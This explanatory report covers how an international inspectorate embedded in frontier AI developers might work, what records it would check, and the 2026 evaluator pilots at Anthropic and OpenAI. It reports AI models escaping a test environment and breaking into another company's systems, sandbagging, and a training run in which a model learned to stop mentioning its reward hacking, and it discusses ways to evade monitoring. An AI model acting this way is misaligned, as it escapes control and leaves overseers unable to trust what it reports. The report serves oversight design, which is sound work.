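# Embedded international inspectors at frontier AI developers: design, staff rotation and trust

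## What an embedded international inspectorate is

An embedded international inspectorate for AI would be a body of officials who answer to more than one state, work inside the companies that train the most capable AI systems, and check whether those companies follow agreed safety rules. As of December 2026, no international AI inspectorate exists. The idea borrows from arms control, where foreign inspectors visit weapons sites, and from banking and nuclear power, where national regulators assign staff to watch a single bank or plant. Its advocates want inspectors inside the companies, as well as checks on finished products, because of how developers build and use their models.

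### From raw data to released product

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the computing goes into pre-training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as feeding a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. The network consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Whenever the network makes a mistake, the training program adjusts the weights slightly. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet specialised for a particular task.

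Post-training makes the base model usable. The developer trains it further on examples of the desired behaviour, or uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

During training, developers save copies of the model's weights at different points, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them snapshots). One training run produces many checkpoints, sometimes with variants such as a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. An outsider who tests "the model" is therefore testing one of several versions and has to ask which one it is.

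Then the developer puts the model to work. In external deployment, customers use the model. In internal deployment, the company's own staff and software use it, often well before anyone else does. Anthropic has published dates for one case, Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Early signs in training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic published the system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks, and gave the model to a small number of partners. During the six weeks in between, most of the people who knew about the model or decided what it could access worked for Anthropic.

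### What happens before release

Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why those weeks matter. Companies tend to relax safeguards for internal use, since the users are employees and a less restricted model is more useful to them. Unlike a customer's chatbot, an internal system may be able to read the company's private code, write experimental code and launch training runs. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison its successor's training data.

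Outsiders have little chance of noticing problems with an AI system that its developer uses only internally. A product on sale generates complaints, independent tests and press coverage, while an internal system generates none of these unless something goes badly wrong, as it did in July 2026. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one an unreleased research prototype, had escaped a test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

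A developer's riskiest decision may come earlier than its decision to release a model. Before release, it decides how long to check the model before staff rely on it, how long the model may run unsupervised, and whether the model may help build the next one. The release date is the right time to look for the danger of misuse by outsiders, because such misuse becomes much easier once they have access.

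The law places few checks on these decisions. According to Kwon and Casper, as of January 2026, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover internal use but require only confidential summaries of risk, with no independent way to verify them. The EU's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but the company itself judges which changes are big enough to require a fresh assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress, would have applied its penalties only to external release.

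Definitions of "internal" deployment differ, and an inspector's remit could depend on which one is used. Kwon and Casper count a deployment as internal when the model is available only inside the company. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work, such as AI research or generating training data, whether or not customers can also buy it. Their definition suits an inspectorate better, because under Kwon and Casper's a model would leave the inspectors' remit once it went on sale, even if the company still used it to write code for its successor.

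### Inspectorate, embedded, international

An inspectorate is a standing body whose staff have authority to check compliance with a rule or agreement. Its inspectors can demand to see things, and a refusal counts against whoever refuses. Without a rule to check against, they could describe what a company does but could not find it in breach.

An embedded inspector works inside the developer over months and has standing access to its people, records and systems, which means the inspector does not have to renegotiate access for each question.

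An international inspectorate answers to more than one state. Its authority comes from an agreement between governments, and its findings are shared with at least one government other than that of the host state, where the developer operates. In one form, party-on-party inspection, officials of one country inspect companies in another. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes this for the United States and China. The other form is a treaty body, an international organisation with its own staff and reporting line. An example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

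Either form would serve verification, which *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. It matters that states can assess each other, because a company might completely satisfy its own government while a rival government still has no idea what the company is doing.

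### Who appoints, who pays, who sees, who hears

Several kinds of outsider already examine AI developers or might soon. Their job titles are a poor guide to what they can do, so the table below compares them on four questions. The inspector's row is based on arms-control practice because there are no AI inspectors to describe.

| | Who appoints them? | Who pays them? | What may they see? | Whom do they tell? |
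|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | A treaty body or a foreign state, usually with the host state's consent | The states in the agreement | What the agreement lists | The treaty body or the state that sent them |
| Supervisor | A national regulator | The regulator, often out of fees on the industry | Almost any document, meeting or employee | The regulator, largely in confidence |
| Auditor | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Non-public material, in proportion to the audit | The board and executives, sometimes a regulator; the public may get a summary |
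| Evaluator | The developer, by contract or invitation | The developer, donors or the evaluator's own organisation | What the developer agrees to show | The developer, and the public as far as the terms allow |

Auditors and evaluators are the easiest to confuse because the same organisations currently do both kinds of work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An auditor follows a standard process and states how much confidence the result deserves, whereas an evaluator may test whatever seems worth testing.

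Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of confidence in an audit's findings. The best current work reaches only the lowest. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible. This is a problem for an international inspectorate, because deception by the host is what a rival state would worry about.

Who pays an inspectorate matters mostly because the payer may be able to withdraw the money. Bank supervisors are often funded by fees from the banks they watch, but a bank cannot stop paying or switch to a more lenient supervisor. An audited company can often do both with its auditor, which is why Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement and new payment models.

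### Continuous supervision, with or without a desk

Michael Bennett uses the term "dedicated continuous supervision" for a broad approach to overseeing AI companies in which officials may, but need not, be based on site. Bennett therefore argues that the common picture of strict oversight, an official with an office at the company, is misleading.

Bennett defines supervision as a right to almost any information, combined with discretion over what to ask for and how to respond. Supervision is continuous when information flows often, through daily or weekly reports, automated data feeds, unscheduled questions and regular meetings, with an occasional deep examination of one topic. It is dedicated when particular staff follow a particular company and get to know its habits and key people. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding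 companies. Stationing staff on site is the most extreme form of dedicated supervision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives its resident inspectors offices at power plants, where there is physical machinery to watch. Among bank regulators, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency tends to station staff in banks, while British regulators tend not to.

All this is expensive, and Bennett finds it in full only in finance and nuclear power. Firms in those industries are complicated, can deteriorate quickly between scheduled examinations, and do great damage when they fail. They are also few enough to watch closely. Bennett thinks frontier AI fits this description, with perhaps three to six American companies at the leading edge, and expects its supervision to resemble bank supervision more than nuclear supervision, mostly without inspectors permanently on site. The main exception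 is the examination of a model's internals, which should happen on company premises so that the weights never leave. Bennett concedes that AI lacks the accepted measures of risk that finance and nuclear power have, and that supervisors everywhere depend on information that the company has selected.

The argument seems right for a national regulator, but it is weaker for a foreign inspector. A national regulator that suspects a company has doctored its logs can turn to courts and investigators at home. A foreign inspector has neither, so being able to enter a data centre or question an engineer who wasn't expecting it matters more. Choussat and Khoja therefore ask for both physical access to companies and data centres and read-only access to communications, work logs, code and records of computer use.

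### Three borderline cases

A foreign official who has full remote access to a developer's systems under a treaty, but no desk and no right to enter the building, is carrying out international inspection and, in Bennett's sense, continuous supervision. The official is not embedded, because they see only what somebody has logged and meet only the staff who join the call. A right to turn up in person would fix this, even without a desk. Neither would reveal whether the developer has another site that it never declared. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can fairly easily show what a known team is doing, but can hardly show that no other team exists.

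A private evaluator with a desk and a pass but no legal power is embedded without being an inspector. The evaluators who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026 are in this position. Such work can still be useful. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, a group that tests AI models, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. However, Anthropic had agreed to the exercise. If a company refuses a request, the evaluator can complain, publish if the terms permit it, or leave, and no foreign government has a right to hear about any of it.

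A treaty body that visits once a year is an international inspectorate, but not an embedded one. Annual visits suit things that change slowly, such as a company's lines of responsibility or its safety culture, but they suit models badly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. If inspectors had visited Anthropic in early February 2026 and returned a year later, they would have missed the whole period in which Mythos Preview was used internally but not yet announced, and a successor, Mythos 5, would have been out for months.

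### From an "IAEA for AI" to the July 2026 statement

The comparison with nuclear inspection became prominent in 2023. In May, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need a body like the IAEA, with authority to inspect systems and require audits, to oversee superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In June the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke favourably of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, but added that only member states could create one. Both suggestions concerned the kind of institution needed and left open where its inspectors would be based and what they would examine.

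Researchers then studied what such a body could verify, and much of their work focused on technical methods. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists human-led audits as one of four routes, alongside software records, hardware mechanisms and whistleblower protection. The board finds hardware especially attractive where the parties cannot find an auditor they all trust. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after a few years of serious effort, partly by installing special-purpose hardware. Separately, concern grew about how developers use their AI systems internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes governance of this internal use as apparently absent.

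In June 2026 Anthropic published research on how much of the company's development work its models were doing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported it as a warning and a call for a global pause. On 28 July employees of several rival developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces it with 1,224 signatures, and Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the text. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

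The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and did not mention inspectors. Only roughly 10 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind had signed, according to an early tally that Mowshowitz quotes, which used headcounts from LinkedIn. Still, senior people at competing firms had publicly agreed that no company could safely slow down alone, and a joint slowdown needs some way for each participant to check on the others.

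Choussat and Khoja, both at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, supplied one a week later. They argue that inspections need not wait for new hardware, because AI companies already log experiments, computing jobs and staff communications, and inspectors could read those logs and stand beside the people who produce them. They note that American and Russian inspectors once visited each other's bases and counted warheads by hand. They expect trade secrets to leak to the other side, but argue that capable states can steal most of them anyway. In their view, the obstacle is a lack of political will in Washington and Beijing.

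## What inspectors would check, and what evidence they would need

Inspectors can check a promise only if it is stated as a claim that evidence could disprove. "We test our models carefully before relying on them" is too vague, because a company and a suspicious foreign government could look at the same events and disagree about whether the company had kept its word. The wording also largely determines which records inspectors will need, so it matters as much as the access that Choussat and Khoja ask for.

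### From a promise to a verdict

If governments wanted to require developers to test their models before using them internally, negotiators would have to agree on which models to cover, which tests count and when "use" begins. They might agree that nobody outside the testing team may use a model above a certain size until the developer has run the agreed tests on that checkpoint and a named officer has accepted the results.

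Inspectors would need a record for each part of the claim: the list of checkpoints, the log of who or what gained access to each one and when, the raw test results, and the officer's approval. They would also have to confirm that the developer tested the same checkpoint that staff went on to use. They could do this by comparing the cryptographic hashes of the two files. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and it changes if anybody alters the file, so matching hashes would show that the checkpoints are the same.

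The inspectors then compare the date internal use began with the dates the developer finished its tests. If this rule had applied to Claude Mythos Preview, they would have checked which tests Anthropic had finished by 24 February 2026, when internal use began. They might have found compliance, a breach, or too little evidence to decide.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways of breaking such a rule. A developer may make a false declaration, or it may truthfully declare something forbidden and hope that nobody notices. They suggest increasing the pressure gradually when findings are unclear. Inspectors can ask for an explanation, investigate one matter closely, demand more intrusive checks, or demand a pause in the use of the computers concerned. Refusing to cooperate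 can also count as a breach, as it does in nuclear inspection.

Even a correct verdict applies only to the claim as written. Baker and colleagues warn that a technical rule, such as a maximum benchmark score, may not capture the harm that governments wanted to prevent. In the example above, the agreed tests might be too easy, or the model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open problems in testing.

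### Four claims and their records

The table applies the same method to four rules that an international agreement might contain.

| Claim | Main records | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| No undeclared large training run | Chip inventories, job logs, power readings, chip makers' sales records | Chips or computing time that no declared site or job explains |
| No AI research by AI systems alone, beyond an agreed limit | Job submissions, approvals, code changes, transcripts of the AI systems' work | An AI system started a training run, or worked past the time limit, without a person's approval |
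| Required safety tests before internal use | Checkpoint list, hashes, access logs, raw test results | Staff had access before the tests ended, or the developer tested another checkpoint |
| Every serious incident reported | Security alerts, monitoring flags, staff messages, incident reports | An event met the definition and nobody reported it |

Inspectors would check for undeclared training runs mostly by accounting for computing time. Baker and colleagues propose this approach because chips are easier to count than data or algorithms. They define "large-scale" computing use as the equivalent of thousands of high-end chips running for several months. A data centre with 10,000 chips, for example, has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If declared jobs explain 6.5 million and repairs and idle time another 400,000, then 300,000 chip-hours are unaccounted for. That equals about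 417 chips running all month, too few for a large-scale run. Ten such data centres with the same gap could together support one if the gap lasted several months.

A developer could hide a run by overstating idle time. Inspectors would compare the logs with power readings, since busy chips draw much more power than idle ones. A developer could also pass the run off as permitted work that went slowly. To detect this, Baker and colleagues suggest estimating how long the declared work should have taken.

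The limit on AI research by AI systems is harder to write. Choussat and Khoja suggest several versions. Inspectors could examine the jobs that use the most computing power and ask whether they are meant to make models more capable. They could cap how long AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) may work unsupervised, and monitor how much computing power the company uses to run its own models. They could also forbid AI systems to start training runs or authorise deployments.

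Inspectors can check compliance with that last prohibition in the job logs, which can distinguish an engineer's account from an agent's. But an engineer could formally comply by approving 400 agent-written experiments in an afternoon without reviewing any of them. The timestamps would show that the approvals came too quickly for a real review, and inspectors could confirm this by asking the engineer to explain a few of the experiments.

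A company may prefer not to record some incidents, and inspectors who start from its incident reports can confirm only that the reported incidents happened. They need to sample the raw alerts and staff messages instead, and check whether each one led to a report or to a good reason for not making one. It helps if the rule defines a serious incident by what happened, such as a model gaining access nobody had granted it, so that a manager cannot decide afterwards that the event was minor. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had a victim outside OpenAI who could have spoken up, but when an incident stays inside the developer's own network, the only witnesses work for the developer.

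### Whole-lab inspection

Choussat and Khoja propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would have physical and read-only access. This would supply nearly all of these records at once, including staff messages, work logs, code and compute telemetry (automatic readings of what the chips are doing). They compare this access to that of a chief information security officer, who can see almost everything on a company's network, except that the inspectors couldn't change anything.

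AI companies already keep logs, and most reportedly also record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data. Giving inspectors access to all of this may require little more than new read-only accounts.

The inspectors would also question staff about their work and examine equipment by hand. No team of people could read everything a large company writes down, so AI tools would search the records for possible violations and pass any they find to a person. These tools could be the company's own agents or outside systems that the inspectors trust.

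Choussat and Khoja think embedded inspectors would allow quite detailed rules. Inspectors could measure how much more capable a model becomes in post-training and see which skills its training data target. Governments could then, for example, permit training for medicine while restricting other areas. They might also allow post-training that makes models safer, as long as it does not make them much more capable. Inspectors could also confirm that a data centre can run models but not train them, or that an emergency shutdown works.

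Choussat and Khoja write that detecting forbidden training runs "may be largely trivial" with inspectors inside. The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues gives reasons to doubt this. One is that a visitor to a data centre can see the building's layout, the equipment and how it is connected, but not what the chips are calculating. Harack and colleagues regard this as mostly good news, because a visit reveals few secrets. But it also means that physical access supports claims about training only when combined with logs or instruments.

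Harack and colleagues consider physical inspection practical for three purposes: confirming that a data centre contains the declared hardware, rechecking parts of it after repairs or when suspicion arises, and making random checks that somebody has to do on site. The world has millions of AI chips, so inspecting all of them frequently would be impossible. They also doubt that people looking directly at a huge dataset or a model's weights would learn much beyond what their software had already found. They think people could usefully judge smaller things, such as a written plan for how a company will use a model.

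The two reports differ more on interviews. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations on its own. Three are security features inside chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters, all of which need years of development. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence, which depend on people and could start much sooner. Large secrets are hard to keep when many people know them, and developers have listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. Still, Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective interviews would be, because that depends on how well the people helping to hide a violation can lie.

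Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic about interviews. They expect interviews to work where the stakes are low but to achieve little in a secret government project, because a state can keep witnesses away from inspectors, give secret work only to loyal staff, or threaten people's families.

Whole-lab inspection would probably catch a company that hides a training run from its own government. The company would have to deceive its staff or make them accomplices, and keep its logs, power use and spending consistent, while any employee might report it. Inspection is weakest when a state organises the deception itself, because the state can prepare the logs and the witnesses together. A rival government would worry about this case most.

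Baker and colleagues expect that AI development may need fewer people as AI systems take over the engineering, which would leave fewer potential witnesses. This would most affect checks on the limit on AI research by AI systems, because the more research a company hands to AI systems in breach of that limit, the fewer employees know the details.

AI tools that read logs could make up for some of this. Baker and colleagues note that an AI auditor can adapt its tests as it goes and that inspectors can wipe its memory afterwards, which they cannot do with a person. But they say it is unclear when such tools will be reliable enough. Using the company's own agents, as Choussat and Khoja suggest, seems a poor choice when its models are under suspicion. Inspectors could test any tool by planting known violations in the records and counting how many it finds.

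### How many violations a sample would catch

If inspectors cannot read everything, they can review a random sample. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 jobs a month and inspectors review 5% of the logged jobs, picked at random. Suppose too that a reviewer always recognises a violation. Then each prohibited job has a 95% chance of escaping review. If there are 20 prohibited jobs, the chance of catching at least one is

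1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

With 60 prohibited jobs, the chance of detection rises to about 95%. A developer that runs 20 prohibited jobs a month therefore has roughly a one-in-three chance of remaining undetected after one month, but only about a one-in-twenty chance after three.

Reviewers will miss some violations. If they recognise only 80% of those they look at, the chance of detecting each prohibited job falls from 5% to 4%, and the chance of catching at least one of 20 falls from 64% to 56%.

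Reviewers will also raise false alarms. If they wrongly flag 1% of innocent jobs, the 500 reviews would produce about five false alarms a month. If the log contained 20 prohibited jobs, the same reviews would find about one of them on average. Most flags would therefore be mistakes, even at a company that regularly broke the rule, and someone would have to investigate each flag before accusing anyone. If AI tools reviewed all 10,000 jobs, recognising 80% of violations and wrongly flagging 1% of innocent jobs, they would catch about 16 of the 20 prohibited jobs but also give inspectors about 100 false alarms to investigate every month.

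Random sampling works badly against a single large violation. If the forbidden training run is one job among 10,000, a 5% sample will miss it 95% of the time, so it makes sense to examine the biggest jobs first, as Choussat and Khoja propose. Of the 500 jobs in such a sample, inspectors might choose the 100 largest and pick the other 400 at random. They would then see any run big enough to be in the top 100, while their chance of catching at least one of 20 small violations would fall only from 64%, with a fully random sample, to 56%.

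A developer could try to hide a large run by splitting it into a thousand small jobs. Harack and colleagues point out that random tests of small jobs should catch this. With a thousand pieces in the log, a 4% sample would almost certainly include several. Recognising them would be difficult, because a fragment of a training run may look like an ordinary experiment. Baker and colleagues add that small violations are hard to tell from statistical noise with methods based on sampling.

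All these figures assume that the prohibited jobs appear in the log. If the developer leaves them out, inspectors have no chance of finding them, however many jobs they review. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a partial remedy. The developer gives inspectors cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix the contents of its records without revealing them. Inspectors later pick records at random, and the developer has to produce the originals in a secure environment. The commitments prevent the developer from rewriting a record once it knows what the inspectors are looking for.

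The developer could still fail to log a job, so the design includes network taps, whose data inspectors can compare with the log. These tools are still largely a research topic. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, describes a May 2026 meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these and related methods.

### Sites that nobody declared

Even perfect logs from every known data centre would not show inspectors whether a secret one exists. Harack and colleagues explain that a state trying to prove it lacks a capability must somehow rule out every place where the capability could be, whereas it can prove it has one by demonstrating it. Verification regimes therefore start with declarations, which give inspectors specific statements to check before they look for omissions and contradictions. Inspectors can also count chips, because computing power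 is finite and the more chips they account for, the fewer remain for a secret project.

Choussat and Khoja propose having the leading chip producers hand over their production and sales records, and comparing these with the chips at declared sites. Suppose producers have sold a million AI chips into a country. Inspectors find 930,000 at declared sites, see proof that owners have destroyed 40,000, and trace 20,000 to small buyers. That leaves 10,000 chips unaccounted for, only 1% of the total but enough for a large training run by Baker and colleagues' definition. The count therefore has to be very accurate. It is least reliable for chips sold before anyone tracked them, and it misses any that a state makes in secret.

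Electricity use provides a second check. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, 10,000 chips draw 15 megawatts continuously. A utility would notice such a customer, but a large factory can use as much, so inspectors can use power readings only to decide where to look. Satellite images show roughly how big a data centre is, and infrared images can help find one, but neither shows what the computers are doing. Baker and colleagues expect these methods to work less well for data centres that are underground, underwater or disguised as something else, and for training spread over many small sites.

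But hiding a site creates other evidence. Few companies know how to build a data centre underwater, so a state that wanted one would probably have to involve their staff, any of whom might talk. Suppliers of specialised equipment also keep records. Baker and colleagues also suggest copying the IAEA, whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms.

Harack and colleagues give a formula for combining such checks. If a cheat has a probability p₁ of evading one check and p₂ of evading another, and the checks are independent, the probability of evading both is p₁ × p₂. For example, if the probabilities are 20% and 5%, the combined probability is 1%. But independence is a strong assumption. Satellite images and chip makers' records from a third country probably do fail for different reasons. Job logs and staff interviews at a company under state control may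 fail together, because the same officials can falsify the logs and coach the staff. In the worst case, anyone who can evade the stricter check can also evade the other, and the probability stays at 5%.

Choussat and Khoja reasonably argue that the supply chain for advanced chips is unusually concentrated and therefore easy to audit. Harack and colleagues agree about the concentration but deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If that assumption holds, inspectors will need good chip records much more than satellite images, since there may be no large building to photograph.

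### A training mistake at Google

In October 2026 Google disclosed a mistake that would test inspectors in a different way. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad behaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in training through a shortcut, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the written reasoning itself. A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

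Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the penalty's effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, the model's use of words related to hacking fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty made the model less likely to mention its hacks.

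If an agreement barred developers from penalising models for what they write in their reasoning, and a developer broke that rule by mistake, inspectors who read only the reasoning would see fewer and fewer shortcuts and might take this as a good sign. Interviews would not help either if the staff sincerely believed they were following the rule. Inspectors would need the code that calculates rewards and penalties, a record of which text it received, and samples of both reasoning and solutions from several checkpoints.

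Inspectors would also have needed a rule that covers small runs, because limits on large-scale computing would not apply to an experiment of this size. A claim about how a developer trains its models therefore needs a different scope from a claim about how much computing it uses, even if the same inspectors check both.

### A limit based on perplexity

Some rules are easy to check but may not achieve much. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November that AI companies compare their models using a measure called perplexity and adopt shared safety limits based partly on it. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

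Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers often report its natural logarithm, called the loss, and lower values mean better predictions. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

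The measure is attractive to inspectors because anyone with the weights and the test text can recalculate it and get practically the same number, without judging anyone's intentions.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after pre-training and leaves out what the model later learns from reinforcement learning. In an example the Rupture Brief takes from Kaplan's data, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. A limit on loss alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan fears may be more dangerous. Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game.

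A company close to the limit would want its model to look worse than it is. It could choose a test text that is harder to predict, or end pre-training just before the limit and call the rest of the work post-training. Each company currently measures loss on its own private code, so nobody can compare the results directly.

Inspectors could prevent some of this. They could keep a secret test text, run it themselves on the model at the end of pre-training, and examine the records of all later training. But they would also have to test the finished model's capabilities, so the limit would no longer depend on a single number that anyone can recalculate.

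OpenAI has also made a claim that would be simpler to verify. The Rupture Brief reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, but they named no outside body that could confirm it. Inspectors with access to OpenAI's job logs, chip inventories and power readings for that month could check whether its known data centres had stopped this work. They would need evidence from outside the company to rule out training elsewhere.

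## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators" (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei named METR as a suitable evaluator, compared the arrangement to bank supervision, and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for competitors.

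OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge on 12 September, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The same month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

The accord set no dates, but in early December the companies agreed some deadlines with the US administration's AI task force, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

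The pledges and the accord are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The December commitments also require less than Amodei and Altman promised. A company could apparently meet them by hiring an auditor who reads selected documents off-site.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, explains why that would not be enough in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the July break-in at Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that someone who receives only the model cannot examine, such as whether monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm.

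### The terms of access

Anthropic began first. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it started giving a METR team employee-like access on 15 October. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a consulting firm, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It would therefore show the evidence to outsiders, who would publish what they could, along with their reasoned conclusions.

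Anthropic gave the six members of the METR team company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), describes their access to tools and systems as almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk team and adds that the company cannot veto publication of the risk analysis.

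OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, which it presented in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside neural networks. Apollo and Transluce have published their own accounts of the terms, Apollo in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

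| Placement | Task and scale | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments; six people | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | No company veto; Anthropic may require redaction of certain sensitive information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers; six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records, conversations with researchers | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information; special rule for what employees say |
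| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Subject to OpenAI's general protocols for embedded assessments |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, which Goodfire analyses on its own platform | Goodfire will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
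| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

The Anthropic placement comes closest to the pledges. Transluce says its own access at OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also had to approve each team member, screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

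The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters because nobody else outside the company can see these models. Transluce will have at least one to test, but it can publish only what it finds in released models. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety decisions. If OpenAI had a model like Claude Mythos Preview in internal use that winter, Transluce could report its findings on that model to the committee but not to the public.

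Transluce can take a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, and it may go to the committee directly if that fails. It will also publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how each refusal affected its conclusions. Apollo has similar rights, which it calls "meta-transparency" and treats as essential. These rights make it harder for OpenAI to benefit from a favourable report while hiding how little the evaluators saw, but they cannot force the company to hand anything over.

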